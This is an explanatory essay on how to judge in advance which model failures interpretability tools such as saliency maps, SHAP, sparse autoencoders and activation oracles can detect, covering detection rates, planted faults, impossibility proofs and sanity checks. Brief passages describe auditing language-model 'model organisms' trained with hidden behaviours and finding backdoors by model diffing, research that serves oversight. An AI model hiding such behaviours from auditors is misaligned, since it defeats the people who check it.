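# Deciding in advance which failures an interpretability tool can diagnose

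## What does it mean for a tool to diagnose a failure?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. This needs studying because the people who build neural networks design the training procedure but don't choose what it produces (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An interpretability tool is any method that produces information about the reasons for a model's behaviour. Some tools draw a heat map over a photograph, while others describe a model's internal states in words. Engineers would like to use them roughly as doctors use tests, to find what is wrong with a model before it does harm. But each tool reveals some kinds of fault and misses others, and many also raise false alarms. Engineers usually have to choose a tool before they know what the fault is.

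*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault of the kind she might face. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language.) The paper examines two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two did about equally well on "horse", with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the other. But the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. When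 Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tag had been in the benchmark for almost a decade without anyone remarking on it.

Medical images contain similar marks. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of an existing model of chest X-rays and reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. But on the more varied of its two image sources, the classifier wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays from patients without the disease. Using heat maps, the researchers traced these errors to the underlying model, which treated pairs of X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them.

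*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who is given a trained model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. If the test images carry the same tags, the model can still score highly, so she can't detect the problem from its test score.

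### Confirming, discovering, ruling out

For this engineer, "diagnosing" can mean confirming a fault she already suspects, finding whatever is wrong when she has no particular fault in mind, or ruling failures out so that the hospital can start using the model.

Confirming is the easiest of these. Someone who already suspects the horse tag knows which photographs to give the tool, which class to ask about and which corner to check. Adebayo and colleagues rely on this knowledge when they advise practitioners to compute the heat map on inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it. An engineer without the suspicion may never pick such an input, and then the tool has nothing to mark. For this case, the researchers devised a separate measure that compares a faulty model's explanations with a sound model's on ordinary images that lack the signal. If the two sets look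 alike, the explanations wouldn't alert her to the fault, even if the tool works well on images with the tag.

The horse study also shows that a method that can discover a fault may not be able to rule one out. On horses, the deep network was the sound model, since cutting out the tag left its answer virtually unchanged. But it recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding, the strips that make a rectangular photograph square, which in aeroplane pictures were mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through the heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. It emerged only when a program clustered the heat maps and those for "aeroplane" fell into unusually distinct groups. The inspection that exposed the tag in the other classifier would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the deep network had no fault.

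Finding one fault proves that a tool can find faults of that kind. To infer from a clean result that a fault is absent, an engineer has to know how often the tool misses that kind of fault, and she needs that rate for every kind she wants to rule out.

A tool can also be poor at confirming and good at discovering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is true of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into many separate features. In one evaluation they review, of 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier built on these features did no better than one built directly on the model's internal states. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the features come from an imperfect copy of those states and so hold less information. But the direct classifier needs someone to name the concept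 first, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for. Their case for discovery rests on a few positive results, such as finding which themes in news headlines predict reader engagement, which is quite different from finding a fault in a model. Still, the distinction holds up, and a tool's score at confirming, good or bad, is only weak evidence of its value for discovery.

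Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly distinguish between repairing known faults, detecting faulty reasoning behind correct-looking outputs, and predicting failures before they occur. They require a claim that an experiment could refute for repair, findings that recur from run to run for detection, and claims that hold on untried inputs for prediction. Ruling out failures is more demanding than predicting them, since a tool may predict several failures correctly and miss the one that matters.

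### The tools

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, like the heat map in the horse case. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output value f(x) among the d input variables so that their scores R₁ + … + R_d add up to f(x). Gradient methods instead measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

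Concept-based methods measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag". The user supplies examples of the concept, so these methods only measure concepts that someone has thought of.

To trace a prediction back to the training data, engineers can rank the training examples by their effect on the model's loss or prediction for a given test input, usually with influence functions. If a model misreads an X-ray and many of the top-ranked training images share a tag, that tag is a clue to the cause of the error.

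Input synthesis does not need a dataset. An optimiser constructs images that push the model towards a chosen output, and researchers hope these images will show the trigger of a fault (the input feature that brings it out). This is useful because a tool that needs a dataset cannot reveal a failure whose trigger the dataset lacks, as Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They suspect that this dependence on datasets partly explains why people have found so few previously unknown bugs with interpretability tools.

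The other common tools are used mostly on language models. They are white-box tools, meaning they read or change a model's internals, usually its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy an activation vector x through a longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero. One common version minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the copy. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second pushes entries of z towards zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which each entry, or feature, is large and give it a name such as "Arabic text".

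The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and puts them through the model's final step, which turns them into scores for the next word. The result is a list of the words the model would score highest if it stopped at that layer.

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions, in words, about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give an oracle the activations of a model trained to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it. When asked a plain question, the oracle names the word. However, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles are hard to evaluate because they may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

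Steering changes a model's activations, and investigators then observe the effect on its output. They usually subtract the activations for one kind of prompt from those for its opposite, such as dishonest prompts from honest ones, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs.

Model diffing compares a model with its earlier version to find what a round of training changed. One technique, the crosscoder, joins both models' activations on the same text and learns a single set of sparse features for the pair. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that features that reconstruct only the newer model's activations should point to what changed, but suggests that this approach may be too indirect for finding hidden triggers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different architectures and checks the relevant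 features by steering with them.

### Hits, false alarms and uplift

Suppose an engineer uses the same tool to examine 200 X-ray classifiers, 40 of which rely on a hospital tag. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not rely on it | 24 | 136 | 160 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty models that the engineer flags, 30 of 40 or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound models that she flags, 24 of 160 or 15%. The two rates need to be read together, since an engineer who flagged every model would detect every fault. With only 40 faulty models, the 75% is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%.

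These tools can produce false alarms. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It reports that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

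Someone has to interpret a heat map to get a yes or no from it, so the table also depends on who reads the map and how readily they flag a failure. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the investigator is an AI agent that tries to identify a language model's hidden behaviour. It submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right, with no penalty for the wrong ones. That rule is reasonable for producing leads, but lenient if someone has to act on each of them.

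Uplift is the improvement over what the same investigator achieves without the tool. If our engineer, using only the X-rays and the predictions, flags 22 of the 40 faulty models (55%) with no more false alarms than with the tool, the tool's uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift can be negative. The agent in AuditBench succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat access, but in only 22.3% when it also had a tool that steered the target model towards honesty.

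A tool's coverage is the set of failure classes for which its detection rate is known and high enough to be useful. A failure class is a kind of fault with a shared cause, such as reliance on an irrelevant cue or mislabelled training data. Suppose the engineer's tool catches 75% of visible tags and 5% of mislabelled training sets, and has never been tested on blurred backgrounds. Its coverage then includes only the tags, because its detection rate is too low for mislabelled data and unknown for blurred backgrounds.

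### Why researchers plant failures

Filling in such a table requires knowing which models are faulty, and hardly anybody knows this for models in real use. Lapuschkin and colleagues could prove the reliance on the horse tag by editing images, but only after a heat map had made them suspect it. They had no list of all the faults in their two classifiers, and the padding shows how incomplete such a list would have been. A detection rate is the number of faults found divided by the number present, including those that everybody missed. The false alarm rate is hard to measure for a similar reason, because it requires models that are known to be sound.

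The relevant knowledge is about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's prediction. For example, a hospital tag in a knee image has no bearing on arthritis, but if a model relies on the tag, a correct explanation marks it. A heat map that highlighted the knee joint instead would be wrong, even if it looked right to a radiologist.

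Researchers plant failures in models so that they know the correct diagnosis. Adding a mark to some images isn't enough, because a model might ignore the mark and learn from the rest of the picture. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) deals with this by reassigning labels until the original content predicts them poorly, then inserting a watermark that predicts them well, so that a model can score highly only by using the watermark. Adebayo and colleagues instead check afterwards whether the model uses the planted signal. They add the signal to images that the model does not already assign to the associated class, and count how often the answer switches to that class. They classify models that switch more than 85% of the time as faulty, and models that stay below 10% for every signal and class as sound.

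A language model trained to have a known undesired or unusual behaviour is usually called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. AuditBench contains 56 of them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 for *Pando*. Each makes yes-or-no decisions using a small decision tree over ten named fields, so the researchers know exactly which fields matter and at what thresholds. They accept that this makes the models somewhat less realistic. Casper and colleagues note that models tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make these triggers easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

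### What a forecast has to state

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare interpretability tools to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray finds a fracture and a heart-rate monitor finds an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. The researchers want claims about interpretability tools to be just as narrow. They consider "debugging" too broad a use to claim, and suggest something about as specific as finding out whether a model infers a tennis racket from the presence of a person. A forecast made before anyone runs the tool needs the same precision, so it must specify the tool, the failure class, the user, the baseline and the expected detection rate.

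Naming the tool includes saying how its output will be read. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding when they inspected heat maps by eye, but found it when they clustered heat maps produced by the same method.

The class of failure matters because a tool that works on one class may not work on another. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made this their main question in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, and sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the input at the time of use. Finer divisions can matter too. Chen and colleagues separate reliance on an object that usually appears beside the target from reliance on one that rarely does, because a rare pairing gives an investigator fewer images in which to notice the problem.

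The forecast should specify what the user knows and whether she starts with a suspicion, since this determines whether she needs the tool to confirm a failure or discover one. It should also specify whether the user is a person or an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but still did not help their agent, which sometimes neglected the tool or failed to turn its output into a hypothesis.

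The baseline is whatever the user would do otherwise, and it can be strong. In the COVID-19 case, computing accuracy separately for the two image sources reveals the 40% false positive rate without any interpretability tool, as long as someone recorded each image's source. For language models, the obvious baseline is questioning the model. Zhong and colleagues give every method the same ten queries and answers because, if questioning alone would recover the behaviour, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may reflect only better questioning.

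Finally, the forecast should give the expected detection rate as a number, along with the false alarm rate. For the invented example, a complete forecast might be that an engineer with relevance heat maps for 50 test images per class, two hours and no hint of the fault will flag 75% of the models that rely on a visible text tag and 15% of those that do not. It would also include the rates for the same engineer with only the images and predictions, here 55% and 15%. If she then flags 12 of 40 faulty models using the heat maps, the forecast was wrong, but the same result would not refute a vaguer claim such as "heat maps help with debugging".

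## What can be ruled out from the way a tool is built?

An engineer can sometimes show, without running a tool, that it will never reveal a certain fault. Suppose the tool produces exactly the same output, such as the same heat map, for a faulty model and a healthy one. Someone reading that output will flag both models with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, she catches the faulty model nine times out of ten and raises a false alarm about the healthy one just as often. More skill can change the probability, but it can't help her tell the two models apart. If every faulty model in a failure class has a healthy counterpart with the same output, her detection rate on the class equals her false alarm rate on the counterparts.

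This invariance argument covers only what a user can learn from the tool, and she may notice the fault in some other way. When Adebayo and colleagues showed people a dog-breed classifier whose top layer had been reset to untrained weights, the participants rejected it because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its heat maps.

A program that traces the edges in a photograph can't diagnose a model's failures, because it draws the same picture whatever model is under study. But an output that does depend on the model can be just as useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's prediction. It is perfectly faithful to the model, yet it can't distinguish two models that make the same prediction. An engineer needs to distinguish such models, because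 one that relies on a hospital tag may score as well on her test images as one that doesn't.

The argument also applies to tools for language models. Two models with identical first ten layers have the same activations at layer ten on any given text, so a sparse autoencoder that reads only that layer returns the same features for both. It therefore can't reveal a fault that lies entirely in the later layers.

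### Heat maps that lose the upper layers

A less obvious case concerns a popular family of attribution methods for images. To compute an ordinary gradient, a program starts from the output for class k and works back to the pixels, multiplying by one matrix per layer:

∂f_k/∂x = (W₁ᵀM₁)(W₂ᵀM₂) … (WₙᵀMₙ) v_k

Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, M_l switches off the neurons that were inactive, and v_k picks out the class. Raw gradients make noisy pictures, so researchers have devised other rules for the backward pass. One common rule divides each neuron's score among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (the method behind the horse heat maps) all use this rule, which replaces every matrix in the chain with one that has no negative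 entries.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1 as the chain grows. A rank-1 matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, so for any vector v, Cv = c(γᵀv). The result always lies along c, and v affects only its length and sign. Here v carries everything that comes from the upper layers, including the choice of class. The program then rescales the heat map for display, which removes the length.

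In a small invented example, where a score starts hardly matters after four identical layers. Each layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron passes 70% of its score to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, while the second upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%. After one layer, a score that started at the first neuron is split (0.70, 0.30), and one that started at the second is split (0.40, 0.60). After four layers, the splits are (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433).

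The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix combines those columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With repeated multiplication, the cone narrows towards a single line. The proof requires that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Negative entries allow vectors to leave the cone, which is why the plain gradient does not converge in this way.

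Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the convergence is only approximate, and a computer might still detect a difference that no person could see. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured how similar the heat maps were for 200 ImageNet photographs and two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

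The best evidence for the mechanism comes from DeepLIFT, the one method with a modified backward pass that did not converge. Its rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When the researchers removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts. Another version of layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't converge either. It keeps the negative contributions and, in many networks, amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input. So an engineer who knows only that a tool uses "relevance propagation" can't tell whether the proof applies to it.

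The failure class that this rules out is a fault in the upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues describe a realistic one, a coding error that accidentally resets some of a network's weights before use. If the reset affects only the upper layers, the converging methods draw nearly the same map as before. (Experiments that randomise weights on purpose, the usual sanity check, exploit the same effect.)

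The same methods can still be useful for finding other faults. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) note in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that these methods have helped detect spurious correlations. Sixt and colleagues suggest that low-level image features may be enough for some tasks, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. But a map that barely changes with the class can't show which class a highlighted tag supports.

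Researchers disagree about why these methods ignore the upper layers. The rank-1 proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, a related method that also ignores them but whose backward pass is not linear. Zheng and colleagues explain the whole family by arguing that these rules filter out negative terms, which pulls the heat map towards the input image. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, the map approximately reproduces the input. They conclude that the maps represent the input information the model uses, but this is hard to reconcile with their theorem, in which even an untrained network produces a map that looks like the photograph. Under either account, an engineer who suspects a fault in the upper layers would rule these methods out.

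Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory that advocates of relevance propagation cited as a reason to trust it, had not protected users from this problem. The theory requires the user to choose a reference point for each layer. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) found that the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input if these points stay constant around the input, and that the theory can justify any heat map if they vary with the input.

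### Attributions that add up

SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't have the convergence problem, and many users consider them more reliable because they satisfy explicit axioms. SHAP averages the effect of fixing a feature at its actual value over all combinations of other features that might already be fixed. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input.

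Both are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity requires that when a model has no interactions between features, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), the score of feature j equals the score it would get from f_j alone.

Scores can meet these requirements without helping users answer the questions they usually have, even though the requirements sound sensible. For example, if a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever f does between 0 and 1.

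| Model | Output at 0 | at 0.9 | at 1 | at 1.1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | −1 |
| h(x) = x − x² | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the output is a loan applicant's score and the feature is her income. Income has an attribution of 1 under both f and g, but a small rise in income raises her score under f and lowers it under g. By the invariance argument, nobody can tell from the attribution which model scored her. Under h, the attribution is 0 even though the output responds to the feature. If the feature were the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer might wrongly conclude that the model ignored it.

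Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this happens for every complete and linear method and at every input, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet.

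The proof generalises the example. Because the attribution depends on the baseline, one can leave the model unchanged near the input and change it further away until the feature's attribution is exactly φ, for any behaviour near the input and any number φ. So for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, or sensitive and insensitive, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution. The detection rate a user can guarantee across all models with the fault is therefore no higher than her worst false alarm rate across the models without it, which is no better than she could do by guessing.

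The plain gradient does better when the question is local enough. It gives 1 for f and −1 for g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to a feature if the changes are small enough. But it would mislead someone who asked what happens under g when the feature drops to 0. The slope suggests that the output would rise, but it falls from 1 to 0, as the attribution of 1 correctly implies. A survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), traces many of their known failures to such mismatches between a user's question and a method's design, and often to an unreported choice, such as the baseline.

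Bilodeau and colleagues draw a practical conclusion: define the task, then test it directly by running the model many times. To find out whether the output depends on one feature, an engineer can set the feature to n random values within a distance δ and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the test never flags a model that ignores the feature, and it detects one that depends on it with probability

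1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, so five runs expose it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, but the engineer has to know which ten pixels to vary, so the method is mainly useful for confirming an existing suspicion.

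### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility result concerns what happens when someone trains the model again. Many users want a ranking of features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and a model can lean on either, no ranking can have all of these properties:

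- It is faithful: if a model's attribution is higher for feature j than for feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete: it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

The proof's one assumption is that for any two features in a correlated group, some training run gives the first a higher attribution and another gives the second a higher one. For example, a lender's model might use income and the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of them on top, say income, and a stable ranking must keep it there for every retrained model. But some retrained model relies more on the debt ratio, and a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio on top for that model, so no ranking can be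 complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

The result's assumption holds if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm is not built to favor either, because swapping the features in any model then gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. It fails if training always produces the same model. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and a large enough difference in importance may persist across retraining. Still, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

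They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between features that the average can't separate. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what models of this kind tend to learn, but less suitable for an engineer who has to approve one particular model. Suppose a hospital's tag and the grain of its scanner both identify the hospital. The average might rank them equally while the model she is about to release relies on the tag alone. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for that model, but she can't assume the ranking will still hold after retraining.

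### How far the proofs reach

Some of these results apply more directly than others to the models people train. The convergence proof depends mainly on the signs of the matrix entries, which the backward rule guarantees for any network, and measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 confirm the convergence. The theorem on complete and linear methods is a worst-case result because it requires a user's test to succeed on every model in a very large class. A single awkward pair of models makes the test fail, though training might seldom produce such pairs.

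To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues first proved an average-case result for a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is random. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution disagrees in sign with the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient and two related local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets.

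The results on the three image datasets are harder to apply to the engineer's problem because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. An engineer checking for a hospital tag looks for a bright patch, and a map can mark the right corner even if its values for individual pixels are unreliable.

Whether an explanation is informative depends on the size of the model class. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it narrows the models that could have produced the prediction to a set less able to fit random labels. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative, because one can give a function any slope at a point by changing it only very close to that point. The gradient becomes informative if she also knows that it is bounded and can't change too quickly. Likewise, SHAP is informative for decision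 trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The researchers conclude that such explanations are unfit for high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. That seems too strong for networks in general, since they also note that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist. An engineer would have to measure whether a given network is smooth enough.

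A tool can still fail even if one of these proofs doesn't apply to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients avoid the convergence problem but still can't guarantee an answer about a watermark. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, because their definition doesn't cover whether a person could extract or use the information. Neither the convergence proof nor the theorem on complete and linear methods applies to the plain gradient, yet it did about as well as guessing on the three image datasets.

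## What does passing a sanity check show?

Few tools come with a proof of what they ignore, but an engineer can test for this. She destroys something the tool's output ought to depend on, such as the model's learned weights, and runs the tool again. If the output hardly changes, the tool fails the sanity check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such checks at a time when researchers often favoured methods whose pictures looked convincing.

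### Randomising weights and labels

In the first check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. They randomised all the weights at once, and also cumulatively, one block at a time starting from the output layer. They also randomised a single layer while keeping the others intact, to find out which layers a heat map depends on.

The second check breaks the link between images and labels. The researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its heat maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

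*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomised Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. It also tested two smaller kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and ran the label check only on these. It compared heat maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without their signs. For photographs it added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares their edges. A heat map and random noise score about 0 on all of these measures.

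The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back to the pixels, failed the weight check on every network. For a model that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a fully random one. Shuffling the labels changed its maps, but they still marked most of the digit.

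Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in its maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected the resemblance. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The choice of measure also matters for GradCAM, which Adebayo and colleagues count as passing even though its SSIM on photographs stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's.

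"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the failing methods to an edge detector, which draws similar pictures without using any model. This similarity can arise in a very simple network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which neighbouring positions gave positive results. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. Even a random filter therefore outlines the objects in a photograph, and a viewer may take the outline of a bird as evidence that the model recognised the bird.

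### Disputes over the verdicts

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients has a simple cause. The method computes

(x − x₀) × (average gradient between x₀ and x)

where x₀ is the baseline. The first factor contains the picture itself and has nothing to do with the model. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, left it out, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was about half as high. Keeping the signs also changes the verdict. Two developers of Integrated Gradients replied to the original study that their method passes if the test uses signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*.

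The result of a sanity check on images may not hold for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the weight check on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. With or without the extra factor, the maps barely resembled the originals. On text, the method scores each of the many numbers that represent a word, then adds up the scores. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, so the input has little effect on the total.

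In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise the more basic objection that a method could describe both the trained and random networks correctly and still fail the check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the same digit that the trained network uses. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

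They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should depend on different parts of the image. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network. It also passed a test on digits with an added shape, where it highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to classify.

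Their evidence is a set of example maps, which can't show how often guided backpropagation gets this right. But one clear case refutes the claim that its maps never depend on the model. Such a case needn't conflict with the finding that the method largely ignores the upper layers, since training on a new task can change the lower layers as well. The espresso task also resembles the engineer's problem, because an X-ray with a hospital tag contains one region that should matter and one that shouldn't. She shouldn't rule out using guided backpropagation to find tags just because it failed on ordinary photographs.

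Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop relevance propagation, found that the weight check ranks methods very differently from a test on the intact model. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each heat map scored highest, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation picked out more influential regions than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did, although they score worse on the weight check. The researchers acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images and that the result depends on how one blurs.

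They attribute part of the discrepancy to noise. One factor in the SSIM of maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. A tool that draws fresh noise every time would thus get a nearly perfect score. An engineer could expose that tool by running it twice on the same model. But gradients in deep networks also look statistically like noise, and they come out the same on every run, so repeating the run wouldn't reveal that noise had improved their score.

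The cascade also leaves much of the model in place. Suppose the lower layers compute φ(x) and the randomised upper layers compute g(φ(x)). If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the whole network, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons in φ also tend to keep their influence. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution, the less active group outweighs it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, randomising one layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

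Binder and colleagues accept that randomising weights should affect an explanation, but they would use the check only to establish whether there is any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to repair the check with two new versions. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, which avoids comparing two maps with an index such as SSIM. A tool that always draws noise should show no increase in complexity on this second version, because its output is equally complex before and after randomisation.

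### From a verdict to a failure class

Even a perfect version of the check would not give the engineer a detection rate. A tool that only printed the sum of a network's weights would pass both checks. The sum changes if she randomises any layer or retrains the network on shuffled labels, but nobody could use it to find a hospital tag.

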